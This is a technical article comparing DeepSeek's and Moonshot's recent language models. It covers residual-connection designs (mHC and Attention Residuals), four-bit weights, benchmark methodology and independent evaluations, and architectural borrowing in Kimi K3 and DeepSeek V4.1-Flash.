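| To stream 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| To stream 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Each row adds up to 1.4, so two streams with equal values grow by 40% per layer. After 24 layers, they are more than 3,000 times as large. Xie and colleagues saw amplification peak at 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss jumped at around step 12,000.

### DeepSeek's constraint

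DeepSeek's solution, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), requires *B* to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. For example, a matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere turns streams with values 10 and 2 into 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The total is still 12, and neither new value is larger than the largest original one. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold for the product of these matrices over any number of layers.

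The constraint keeps the streams from exploding, but they can still average out. In the example, the difference between them shrinks from 8 to 3.2 in one layer, and after ten such layers they would be almost identical. A model can avoid this by learning matrices close to the identity, which leave the streams almost unchanged. Each layer also adds something new to the streams.

To obtain a doubly stochastic matrix, V4 computes 16 unrestricted numbers and applies the exponential function to make them positive. It then runs 20 rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, each of which divides every column by its sum and then every row by its sum. The table shows the first three rounds for a 2 by 2 matrix.

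| | Top row | Bottom row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Round 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.286, 0.714 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| Round 2 | 0.661, 0.339 | 0.328, 0.672 | 0.989, 1.011 |
| Round 3 | 0.666, 0.334 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.999, 1.001 |

The rows add up to 1 after every round, but the columns only get closer to 1. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) argue that the remaining error can build up over many layers. They instead construct *B* as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Any such average is exactly doubly stochastic, so repeated division is unnecessary. In their tests, this did at least as well as mHC and eliminated the remaining instability.

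The main overhead of mHC is moving data. Four streams take four times as much memory as one, and the model has to read and write them at every layer. DeepSeek merged many of these operations and recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them. It puts the remaining overhead at 6.7% of training time.

### Attention over layers

Moonshot's *Attention Residuals* (AttnRes) appeared on 16 March 2026, eleven weeks after the mHC paper. It starts from the observation that a residual connection compresses the outputs of all earlier layers into one running state, much as older recurrent networks did with words. Transformers replaced the recurrent state with attention over all earlier words, and AttnRes similarly replaces the residual state with attention over all earlier layers.

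Each layer *l* has a learned query vector *w*(*l*). Its input is a weighted average of the token's initial vector and all earlier layers' outputs *v*(*i*), with weights proportional to

exp(*w*(*l*) · norm(*v*(*i*))),

where norm scales a vector to a standard size, so that a layer can't gain weight just by producing large outputs. The query is the same for every token, but the outputs are not, so the weights still depend on the text. Moonshot sets all the queries to zero at the start of training, which gives all earlier layers equal weight.

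This full version has to keep every layer's output available. That adds little overhead in a small training run, which stores the outputs anyway, but a lot when a lab spreads the layers over many machines and has to send all the outputs between them. Block AttnRes therefore divides the network into about eight blocks. It adds up the outputs within each block as usual and applies attention only to the block totals and the current block's partial sum. As a result, a later layer can't pick out a single layer from an earlier block.

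Moonshot found that the block version adds less than 4% overhead in training and less than 2% delay when the finished model runs on typical workloads. Reading a 128,000-token prompt takes about 15 GB of extra memory, which Moonshot divides among several processors. The 15 GB figure matches a model with vectors of 7,168 numbers, the width of Kimi K2, so Moonshot was probably already planning for a model much larger than the ones it tested.

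In the largest experiment, Moonshot trained two 48-billion-parameter models with Kimi Linear's architecture on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residual connections and one with Block AttnRes. The AttnRes model did better on 14 of 15 tests and tied on the other. It scored 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 36.9 for the other model, and 57.1 against 53.5 on the MATH test. Most other gains were between one and three points. With only one run of each kind, the size of any single gain is uncertain, but the direction is consistent. The outputs of the AttnRes model's layers also no longer grew steadily with depth.

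Experiments on a smaller model suggest why the method works. The loss was 1.766 with ordinary residuals and 1.737 with full AttnRes. With fixed weights that ignored the content of the outputs, it was 1.749, so choosing by content accounts for about 40% of the gain. When each layer had access to only the last eight outputs and the initial vector, the loss was 1.764, hardly better than ordinary residuals. Access to distant layers therefore seems essential, even though the trained layers give most weight to the one just before them.

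### The one direct test

The work on residual connections includes a direct comparison, unlike the work on long texts. Moonshot cited the mHC paper and tested the method on models of five sizes. The table gives the validation loss for each size.

| Active parameters | Ordinary residuals | mHC | Block AttnRes | Full AttnRes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.906 | 1.909 | 1.899 |
| 241 million | 1.895 | 1.869 | 1.875 | 1.874 |
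| 296 million | 1.829 | 1.807 | 1.809 | 1.804 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 1.747 | 1.746 | 1.737 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.694 | 1.693 | 1.692 |

Both methods clearly beat ordinary residuals, and the gap between them is small. Moonshot concludes that full AttnRes outperforms mHC, which is true for four of the five model sizes. The block version, which Moonshot considers practical for large models, performs about as well as mHC. Moonshot used the settings that worked best for ordinary residuals in every run, so it didn't tune them for either method.

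Moonshot doesn't make clear which version of mHC it ran. It labels the results "mHC(-lite)" and cites Yang and Gao, but elsewhere in the paper it cites DeepSeek's original for the same loss of 1.747. If the two versions perform about equally well, as Yang and Gao found, which one Moonshot ran makes little difference.

Moonshot's stronger argument for AttnRes is that it moves less data than mHC. For a vector of *d* numbers, an ordinary residual connection reads and writes 3*d* numbers per layer. By Moonshot's count, Block AttnRes moves 5.5*d*, full AttnRes 24*d* and mHC 34*d*. But DeepSeek's own table gives the same 34*d* for Hyper-Connections with four streams before any operations are merged, while Moonshot's figures for AttnRes assume an optimised schedule. The measured overheads are much closer, at 6.7% for mHC and less than 4% for AttnRes, though they come from different models on different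 systems.

Neither lab has published a comparison at a larger scale. Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter test didn't include mHC, and the V4 report doesn't cite AttnRes. DeepSeek could hardly have adopted AttnRes, because the paper came out less than six weeks before V4, when pre-training must have been largely finished. A lab may not have to choose between mHC and AttnRes. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (October 2026) treats them as complementary, since several streams increase how much the network can carry forward, and attention over layers gives it access to the individual sources.

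### Four-bit weights

The labs' approaches to low-precision weights differ only in the number format. Four bits can represent 16 values. K2.6 uses INT4, which spaces these values evenly, while V4's routed experts use FP4, which places them closer together near zero, where most weights lie. DeepSeek introduced FP4 after pre-training, rounding the weights during further training so that the model could adapt to the loss of precision. Moonshot has used a similar method since Kimi K2 Thinking, but DeepSeek cites no Moonshot work on this. The immediate benefit is a smaller model, because current processors are no faster at multiplying four-bit weights by eight-bit inputs than at multiplying two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make this operation a third more efficient.

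## How the two models were tested against each other

The main results table in *DeepSeek-V4* has 19 scores for K2.6, which had come out four days earlier. V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beat K2.6 on 15 of these tests and lost on the other four. The last column of the table below marks the 12 K2.6 scores that Moonshot had published itself. All scores are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a rating.

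| Test | What it measures | K2.6 | V4-Pro | K2.6 score from Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing difficult problems in real software | 58.6 | 55.4 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in Python projects | 80.2 | 80.6 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 76.7 | 76.2 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completing tasks on a command line | 66.7 | 67.9 | Yes |
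| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 83.2 | 83.4 | Yes |
| Toolathlon | Working with many software tools | 50.0 | 51.8 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert questions from many fields | 36.4 | 37.7 | Yes |
| HLE with tools | The same with web search and code | 54.0 | 48.2 | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90.5 | 90.1 | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 89.6 | 93.5 | Yes |
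| HMMT February 2026 | A student maths competition | 92.7 | 95.2 | Yes |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad maths with short answers | 86.0 | 89.8 | Yes |
| MCPAtlas | Using tools through a common interface standard | 66.6 | 73.6 | No |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Recalling short facts | 36.9 | 57.9 | No |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | Recalling short facts in Chinese | 75.9 | 84.4 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 87.1 | 87.5 | No |
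| Apex | Very hard competition maths | 24.0 | 38.3 | No |
| Apex Shortlist | Hard competition maths | 75.5 | 90.2 | No |
| GDPval-AA | Office work such as reports and presentations | 1482 | 1554 | No |

Three more K2.6 entries are blank. DeepSeek's explanation, that servers were busy, can account for only one of them, a competitive programming rating. The other two are for tests on a million tokens of text, about four times as much as K2.6 can process.

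The size of V4-Pro's lead depends heavily on where the K2.6 score comes from. On the 12 tests with Moonshot's own figures, V4-Pro is ahead by an average of 0.4 points. On the other six tests with percentage scores, it is ahead by an average of 11 points. Labs tend to publish the tests on which their models do well, so Moonshot's selection probably favors K2.6, and the difference doesn't have to mean that DeepSeek tested K2.6 unfairly. But DeepSeek doesn't describe the settings it used for K2.6, and the scores for MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA-Verified may, as mentioned earlier, really be K2.5's. V4-Pro's largest lead, 21 points on SimpleQA-Verified, is therefore one of the least certain.

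DeepSeek says that larger models retain more facts, which would favour V4-Pro on such a test. Size can't fully explain the results, though, because V4-Flash scored 34.1 with 284 billion parameters, and K2.6, with a trillion, scored much closer to V4-Flash than to V4-Pro.

### Mistakes in the comparison

DeepSeek writes in its report that V4-Pro "marginally outperforms Kimi and GLM" on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE (GLM refers to Z.ai's GLM-5.1). This is wrong for GPQA, where the report's own table lists K2.6 at 90.5 and V4-Pro at 90.1. The difference is less than one of the test's 198 questions, so the two models are effectively tied.

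DeepSeek also writes that V4-Pro, K2.6 and GLM-5.1 all lag behind closed models on coding tasks for agents. But on SWE-Bench Pro, K2.6 has the highest score in the table and GLM-5.1 the second highest. GPT-5.4, the best closed model on that test, scored 57.7.

The two rows for HLE have a different problem. Some of the exam's questions include images. V4 accepts only text, so DeepSeek presumably tested it on the text-only questions. Moonshot AI lists K2.6's scores on both versions:

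| K2.6 on HLE | Full set | Text-only questions | In DeepSeek's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 34.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| With tools | 54.0 | 55.5 | 54.0 |

So DeepSeek used K2.6's text-only score in the row without tools and its full-set score in the row with tools. If V4-Pro's scores are text-only, K2.6's lead with tools should be 7.3 points instead of 5.8. The closed models' scores without tools match the full-set scores on Moonshot's card, so the row without tools mixes results from two sets of questions.

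### Different test conditions

Testing a model as an agent requires a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes the results back and controls when the run ends. Each lab used its own harness for most of these tests, and the limits differed too.

| | K2.6, tested by Moonshot | V4-Pro, tested by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for SWE-Bench | Command line, four file tools and a submit tool | Command line and one file-editing tool |
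| Harness for Terminal-Bench | Terminus-2, the test's default | Internal |
| Context for coding and search agents | 262,144 tokens | 512K tokens |
| Maximum steps for coding and search agents | Not stated | 500 |
| Limit on reasoning tests | 98,304 tokens of output | 384K tokens of context |
| Runs averaged in coding tests | 10 | Not stated |

V4-Pro therefore had about twice as much room as K2.6 for agent tasks and could reason nearly four times as long about a single question. For maths tests, DeepSeek also prompted it for a rigorous proof along with the answer.

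DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro at a lower setting, High, with a 128K-token context for reasoning tests, and the results suggest how much the extra reasoning matters. At that setting, V4-Pro scored 34.5 on HLE, 63.3 on Terminal-Bench and 80.4 on BrowseComp, all lower than K2.6. K2.6 would lead on seven of the eight agent tests with percentage scores, and V4-Pro only on MCPAtlas. DeepSeek trained the two settings with different penalties for long answers, so they differ in more than the context limit. Comparing each model at its best is reasonable, but the ranking on four of the eight agent tests depends on which V4-Pro setting is used.

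GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench score also differs between the two labs' tables. Moonshot tested GPT-5.4 and K2.6 under the same conditions and got 65.4 for GPT-5.4 and 66.7 for K2.6. DeepSeek's table lists 75.1 for GPT-5.4, probably OpenAI's own figure, and the same 66.7 for K2.6. K2.6 is therefore slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in Moonshot's table and 8.4 points behind it in DeepSeek's.

### Clearing a full context

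The labs' methods were closer on BrowseComp, where both used DeepSeek-V3.2's "discard-all" procedure. Once the agent's context passes a set limit, the harness deletes all tool calls and results, and the agent starts again from the original question.

With discard-all, the agent loses everything it had found, including useful clues, but gains room for a fresh attempt. The fresh attempt is often more useful than the old record when that record is mostly failed searches. Discard-all raised K2.5's score by about 14 points, while K2.6 and V4-Pro are only 0.2 points apart, so a comparison in which only one lab used it could not have shown which model was better.

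The conditions still weren't identical. V4-Pro had a context of 512K tokens, so it could collect about twice as much as K2.6 before it filled its context. Moonshot also reports a score of 86.3 for K2.6 with its agent swarm. DeepSeek leaves that score out, which is arguably fair because a swarm is a team of agents.

For other tests, Moonshot handled a full context differently. On HLE with tools, it kept the latest round of tool messages and deleted the rest. On DeepSearchQA, another search test, it counted any task that outgrew the context as a failure.

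### Keeping earlier reasoning

Both models can also keep their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Moonshot's model card gives the example of a user who asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its hidden reasoning and gives the user the first three. The user then asks for the other two. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to make up new ones. An agent partway through a long programming task would similarly lose its plans and its record of the ideas it had ruled out.

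K2.6 keeps its earlier reasoning only if the developer turns the option on, which Moonshot did for Terminal-Bench. V4 keeps it automatically, but only in conversations that use tools in the standard way. Some harnesses, including Terminus, send the output of each command as if the user had typed it. DeepSeek warns that V4 may then treat the task as an ordinary chat, in which it drops its earlier reasoning at every new message. DeepSeek recommends using non-reasoning models in such harnesses.

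The Terminal-Bench scores are hard to compare because Moonshot ran K2.6 in Terminus-2, while DeepSeek ran V4-Pro in its own harness. DeepSeek reported a 1.2-point lead for V4-Pro. Without reasoning, V4-Pro scored 59.1 in DeepSeek's harness. If both models were run in Terminus-2, V4-Pro could easily score lower than K2.6.

Terminal-Bench also has known faults in some of its task environments. DeepSeek used the original version for consistency, but says V4-Pro scores about 72 on a verified subset.

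### Independent tests in spring 2026

Outside testers run all models through the same software, which removes many of these differences. Two such companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, tested both models as they came out and got very similar results for the two.

| Measure | K2.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 54 | 52 |
| GDPval-AA rating, 24 April | 1484 | 1554 |
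| AA-Omniscience, knowledge score | 6 | −10 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 39% | 94% |
| Cost of running the Intelligence Index | $948 | $1,071 |
| Vals Index | 63.9% | 63.9% |

On 20 April, K2.6 entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place, behind models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that all scored 57. Four days later, V4-Pro came second among open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). The index combined ten tests at the time. K2.6 led the open-weight models on three of them (GPQA, HLE and the scientific programming test SciCode) but was just behind V4-Pro on five others, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. A different selection of tests could therefore have reversed their order.

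V4-Pro had the best GDPval-AA rating of any open-weight model. It led K2.6 by 70 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons. K2.6's rating was 1520 when Artificial Analysis first published it on 20 April. Such ratings can shift as new models are added, which may be why DeepSeek's table gives another slightly different figure.

The clearest difference between the models was in how they handled questions they couldn't answer. The hallucination rate is the share of such questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The knowledge score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, as a percentage of all questions. If *a* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, the score is 100 × (*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)). Solving for *a* gives the following approximate results:

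| AA-Omniscience | K2.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32% | 43% |
| Wrong | 26% | 53% |
| Declined | 41% | 3% |

V4-Pro knows more facts, as DeepSeek's SimpleQA results suggest, but its lead here is only about half as large. It also gives twice as many wrong answers, so K2.6 would probably be the better choice for a user who can't check the answers.

Vals AI evaluated K2.6 on 20 April and V4-Pro on 24 April, according to its *News* (2026). K2.6 scored 63.9%, which placed it first among open-weight models and seventh overall. V4-Pro scored 63.87%, with a margin of error of 1.94 points. "They are basically neck-and-neck," the company's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted as DT Next's *AI Hegemony*. According to the same article, V4 was well ahead of all other open-weight models at generating code.

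Both models scored lower on agent tests when outsiders ran them. On SWE-Bench Verified, K2.6 scored 80.2 in Moonshot's test and 74.5 in Vals AI's. On Terminal-Bench, its score fell from 66.7 to 57.3. V4-Pro scored 80.6 on SWE-Bench Verified in DeepSeek's test and 74 in one by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Changing the harness and settings seems to shift SWE-Bench Verified scores by about six points, while the labs' own figures for the two models differ by only 0.4.

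The centre (CAISI, 2026) says its lower scores are probably due to differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets. It did reproduce DeepSeek's result on GPQA, where the model only answers questions and no harness is used.

### The distance to the frontier

CAISI estimated on 1 May that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It combined results from tests in five fields, using a statistical model in which the probability of solving a task depends on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. V4-Pro scored 800 for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds would be about 12 times V4-Pro's. CAISI published no figures for K2.6 in this evaluation.

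DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in reasoning. CAISI, which had chosen its own tests in advance, found that V4-Pro looked better on the tests DeepSeek had chosen than on others, including two that were not public.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three of CAISI's nine tests accounted for most of the gap. On one of them, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI had run V4-Pro on only part of it and estimated the rest. They also argued that a simple standard harness understates what models can do, because developers train them to work in full programming tools such as Claude Code. That is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but it applies to closed models too, so it doesn't show that the gap is smaller. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

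Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading models since January 2026. It scored K2.6 at 151.6 and GPT-5.5 at 158.2. The uncertainty range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes GPT-5.5's score, so K2.6's exact position is unclear.

Both labs' tables compared their models with slightly outdated rivals, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the day before V4 came out, so DeepSeek could hardly have included it. Moonshot knew about Opus 4.7, because it took other models' scores on one test from Anthropic's documentation for that model.

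By 30 April, GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked K2.6 joint first among open-weight models with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. The open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on the hardest tests. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K2.6, V4-Pro and MiMo scored between 4% and 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%.

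The spring scores can't be compared directly with later ones, because both testing companies have since revised their indexes. *GPT-5.6 Terra vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, by Artificial Analysis, lists the April version of V4-Pro at 45 points instead of 52, although the model hasn't changed. On the revised GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K2.6 at 1190 in July and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1760. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 96% of comparisons between the two. K2.6 ranked seventh on the Vals Index in April, but in September the best open-weight model ranked only 15th overall (Vals AI, 2026).

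## Whether the exchange continued in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash

The two labs kept borrowing from each other after April 2026, and on balance the borrowing grew a little. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, each with a full technical report. K3 uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) in fewer layers than K2.6 does, but in November Moonshot adopted a newer DeepSeek attention design for K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek kept Muon and used more of Moonshot's training methods than it had for V4. Each lab kept its own designs where the two had developed rival architectures, so K3 doesn't use DeepSeek's CSA or mHC, and V4.1-Flash doesn't use Moonshot's KDA or AttnRes.

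| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in Engram |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104 billion | 49 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |
| Layers | 61 | 93 | 61 | 40 |
| Layers that store a growing cache | 61 | 24 | 61 | 4 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 | 384 | 384 |
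| Active routed experts | 8 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Residual connection | Ordinary | AttnRes | mHC | Simplified mHC |

### What remains of DeepSeek's design in K3

K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 layers with a gated version of MLA, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. That is close to the three-to-one ratio Moonshot chose for Kimi Linear. Moonshot therefore uses MLA, DeepSeek's attention design, in about a quarter of K3's layers, down from every layer in K2.6.

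As in Kimi Linear, K3 relies on those layers for exact recall, and they hold nearly all of the cache when the text is long. If each entry has 512 numbers at 16 bits, like K2.6's latent vectors, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 25 GB, whereas K2.6's design would need 70 GB.

K3's expert layers still follow DeepSeek's plan of many small experts and a router that picks a few. The router picks 16 of 896, a sparsity of 56 by Moonshot's definition, up from 48 in K2. But the newest part of K3's expert design is essentially the LatentMoE design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. K3 compresses a token's vector before the experts process it, which makes each expert smaller.

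Moonshot also replaced its method for balancing the load across experts with one it calls Quantile Balancing. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes it as an improvement on DeepSeek-V3's method. DeepSeek revised the same method for V4.1-Flash, which processes images as well as text. Each expert now has two adjustable numbers, one for text tokens and one for image tokens, so that an expert overloaded with image tokens doesn't also receive fewer text tokens.

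Moonshot could have adopted mHC for K3 but chose AttnRes, after its tests in March found the two nearly equal. It probably had no time to adopt CSA, which DeepSeek published less than three months before K3's launch. By then, Moonshot had almost certainly settled the design of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

K3 shares one feature with V4 that K2.6 lacks. Moonshot switched its four-bit weights from evenly spaced integers to MXFP4, a floating-point format, three months after DeepSeek released V4 with four-bit floating-point experts. But MXFP4 is an open industry standard that OpenAI's gpt-oss models had already used in 2025, so Moonshot could have adopted it without DeepSeek's example.

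### The 2.5-fold gain in efficiency

The K3 report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the model's "overall scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this is how much a model improves for a given amount of training computation. With K2's methods, Moonshot would have needed roughly 2.5 times as much computation to get an equally good model.

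It doesn't mean that K3 took less compute to train than K2. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters, so each training token takes more than three times as much arithmetic. It also doesn't measure how fast the finished model runs.

Moonshot attributes the gain to the combination of KDA, AttnRes, sparser experts, and better training and data recipes. KDA's share is probably small. In the Kimi Linear tests, combining KDA with MLA took about 14% less computation than using MLA alone, a 1.16-fold gain in efficiency. If that held for K3 and the gains multiply, the other changes would have to supply a factor of about 2.15, some of it from data rather than model design.

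None of the gain can come from MLA or DeepSeek's basic expert design, because K2, the baseline, already had both.

### A separate Muon update for each head

Moonshot changed Muon for K3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists "Per-Head Muon" among the techniques that Moonshot disclosed with the model. DeepSeek uses the same idea in V4.1-Flash under the name head-wise Muon.

A layer's query weights form one large matrix, with a block of rows for each attention head. Ordinary Muon orthogonalises the update for the whole matrix, so the size of one head's update depends on the gradients of the others. Suppose a layer has two heads with one query weight each, and the gradients are 3 and 1. Ordinary Muon treats the two gradients as one matrix, whose only singular value is √10, and divides by it to get updates of 0.95 and 0.32. The per-head version treats each gradient as its own matrix, so both heads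 get an update of 1.

In V4.1-Flash, each layer has 64 heads. The layer computes a query of 512 numbers for each head from a compressed vector of 1,280. Ordinary Muon would work on one matrix of 32,768 by 1,280, while the per-head version works on 64 matrices of 512 by 1,280, which also takes about half as much arithmetic.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the per-head version of Muon did better than the ordinary one, without giving figures, and adds that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 confirm the advantage. This is the closest DeepSeek comes to crediting K3 with a method, but it cites K3 as supporting evidence, not as the source. Z.ai had published GLM-5 in February, five months before K3. DeepSeek had probably chosen the optimizer before Moonshot's K3 report came out in late July, since it trained V4.1-Flash for about 447,000 steps and then put it through reinforcement learning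 before releasing it in September. The citation therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek took the method from K3. The two labs may have arrived at per-head updates independently, or both may have followed Z.ai.

### How V4.1-Flash saves memory

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents, which read far more text than they write. Its 40 layers form two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In V4, every token of a prompt must pass through all the layers, because each layer builds its cache from its own intermediate results. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder layers get their long-range cache from the encoder's final output. Most of the prompt can therefore skip the decoder, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. DeepSeek developed the idea from YOCO, a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues.

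The sliding windows, which hold the latest 128 tokens, don't fit this scheme, because each decoder layer still needs its own recent keys and values. Rebuilding them exactly would require running 2,560 tokens through the decoder (128 for each of its 20 layers). DeepSeek runs only the last 128, which makes the values slightly wrong, but it found that this hardly affected the answers.

The second saving comes from sharing the cache across layers. DeepSeek dropped HCA and uses a simplified CSA that works in three modes:

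- **Full.** The layer builds its own cache entries, scores them with an indexer and selects the best 512.
- **Reindex.** The layer uses an earlier layer's entries but makes its own selection.
- **Reuse.** The layer takes over both the entries and the selection from earlier layers.

Only four of the 40 layers use Full mode, three in the encoder and one in the decoder. The encoder merges every two tokens into one entry, while the decoder keeps one entry per token. V4 merged 4 or 128 tokens into each entry, so V4.1-Flash keeps more detail about each passage. It saves memory by storing that detail in fewer layers.

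DeepSeek gives the size of this cache as 890 bytes per token, and the dimensions in the report give the same figure. Each entry takes 288 bytes, with 512 four-bit numbers and one byte of scaling information for every 16 numbers. Its indexer key takes 68 bytes, with 128 four-bit numbers and the one byte per 32 numbers that the standard MXFP4 format adds.

| Part of the model | Layers in Full mode | Entries per token | Bytes per entry | Bytes per token |
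|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 3 | 1/2 | 356 | 534 |
| Decoder | 1 | 1 | 356 | 356 |
| All | 4 | | | 890 |

The cache for a million tokens takes up about 0.9 GB in V4.1-Flash, compared with about 3.4 GB in V4-Flash and perhaps 25 GB in K3. The gap to K3 would narrow if Moonshot also stored its cache at four bits.

The first indexer in the decoder selects up to 16,384 promising positions, and later indexers choose only from those instead of searching the whole text. As a result, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

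V4.1-Flash's design may have drawbacks. Its base model has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, even without Engram, but scored only 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of long texts, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek warns that selection errors and the approximate sliding windows could cause failures in situations it hasn't tested.

### Engram

V4.1-Flash also has a new kind of memory, which DeepSeek introduced in a January 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues. A transformer normally has to use several layers of computation to recognise a fixed phrase such as "Cape of Good Hope". Engram looks the phrase up in a table instead. At each token, it works as follows:

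1. It takes the last two, three and four tokens as three short phrases.
2. For each phrase, eight fixed formulas compute a row number in eight separate tables of about 16 million rows. Two phrases may land on the same row of one table, but they will rarely do so in all eight.
3. It reads the 24 rows, each with 256 learned numbers.
4. A gate decides from the context how much of the result to add to the model's own calculation.

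V4.1-Flash does this in two of its layers. The tables hold about 196 billion parameters (16 million × 256 × 24 × 2), but each token reads only about 12,000 of them. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the model uses them.

Training such large tables with AdamW would take a lot of memory. DeepSeek replaced it with a method that follows Muon's steps but alternately rescales the update's rows and columns, until all have about the same average size, instead of orthogonalising the update. The method needs as little memory as Muon, and DeepSeek says it also worked better than AdamW. DeepSeek also uses it for the ordinary token vectors and the prediction matrix, so AdamW now trains only small components.

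### Moonshot's work in the V4.1-Flash report

*DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* each cite Moonshot's work seven times, but *DeepSeek-V4* cites two works and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites three. Everything *DeepSeek-V4* adopted from Moonshot came from the Muon paper.

| Moonshot work | What DeepSeek cites it for | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | Optimizer for most weight matrices | Adoption |
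| *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | Weight decay and momentum in Muon | Adoption |
| *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | Size of the updates | Adoption |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Separating the vision encoder during training | Adoption |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Adoption |
| *Kimi K3* | Support for per-head Muon | Mention |
| *Kimi K3* | Rival in tests | Comparison |

DeepSeek scales its updates by 0.18, as in V4, and now notes that this is close to Moonshot's 0.2. It also applies the same factor to the new method for Engram's tables, so Moonshot's way of matching AdamW's update size is now used for parameters that Muon doesn't train.

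DeepSeek's new borrowing from Kimi in V4.1-Flash concerns the vision encoder. The model is the first in the V4 series to accept images, which complicate training because some texts contain many and others none. DeepSeek adopted a design that it credits to K2.5 and to a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Each training step first runs all the images through the vision encoder, then trains the language model, and finally updates the encoder. This lets the language model use the same division of work between processors as in training on text alone.

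DeepSeek borrowed less directly for asynchronous reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from the good ones, and a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch. DeepSeek now starts new answers as others finish, and cites GLM-5 and K2.5 for the approach. It worked out much of the scheduling itself, after two other arrangements made training unstable or stalled it.

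DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens and reports no instability. That makes Muon a less likely cause of the loss spikes in V4, though V4.1-Flash is much smaller than V4-Pro.

### What DeepSeek left out

The report cites neither *Kimi Linear* nor *Attention Residuals*. The dates were enough to explain the absence of AttnRes from V4, but by September both papers had been public for at least six months. DeepSeek lists replacing some layers with "more efficient layers" as one way to shrink a cache, but names no example. K3 does this with KDA. DeepSeek argues that such hybrid designs still have to keep some full attention layers, as K3 does.

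DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data mHC moves, which weakens Moonshot's main argument against it. In V4, each layer had to read the four residual streams several times, first to calculate the mixing weights and then to apply them. In V4.1-Flash, a layer mixes its input with weights calculated one layer earlier, so one pass is enough. By DeepSeek's count, this cuts the traffic per layer from 20*d* to 10*d* for vectors of *d* numbers. Moonshot had put mHC at 34*d* and Block AttnRes at 5.5*d*. DeepSeek doesn't present the change as an answer to Moonshot, and any lab that runs mHC at scale would want it.

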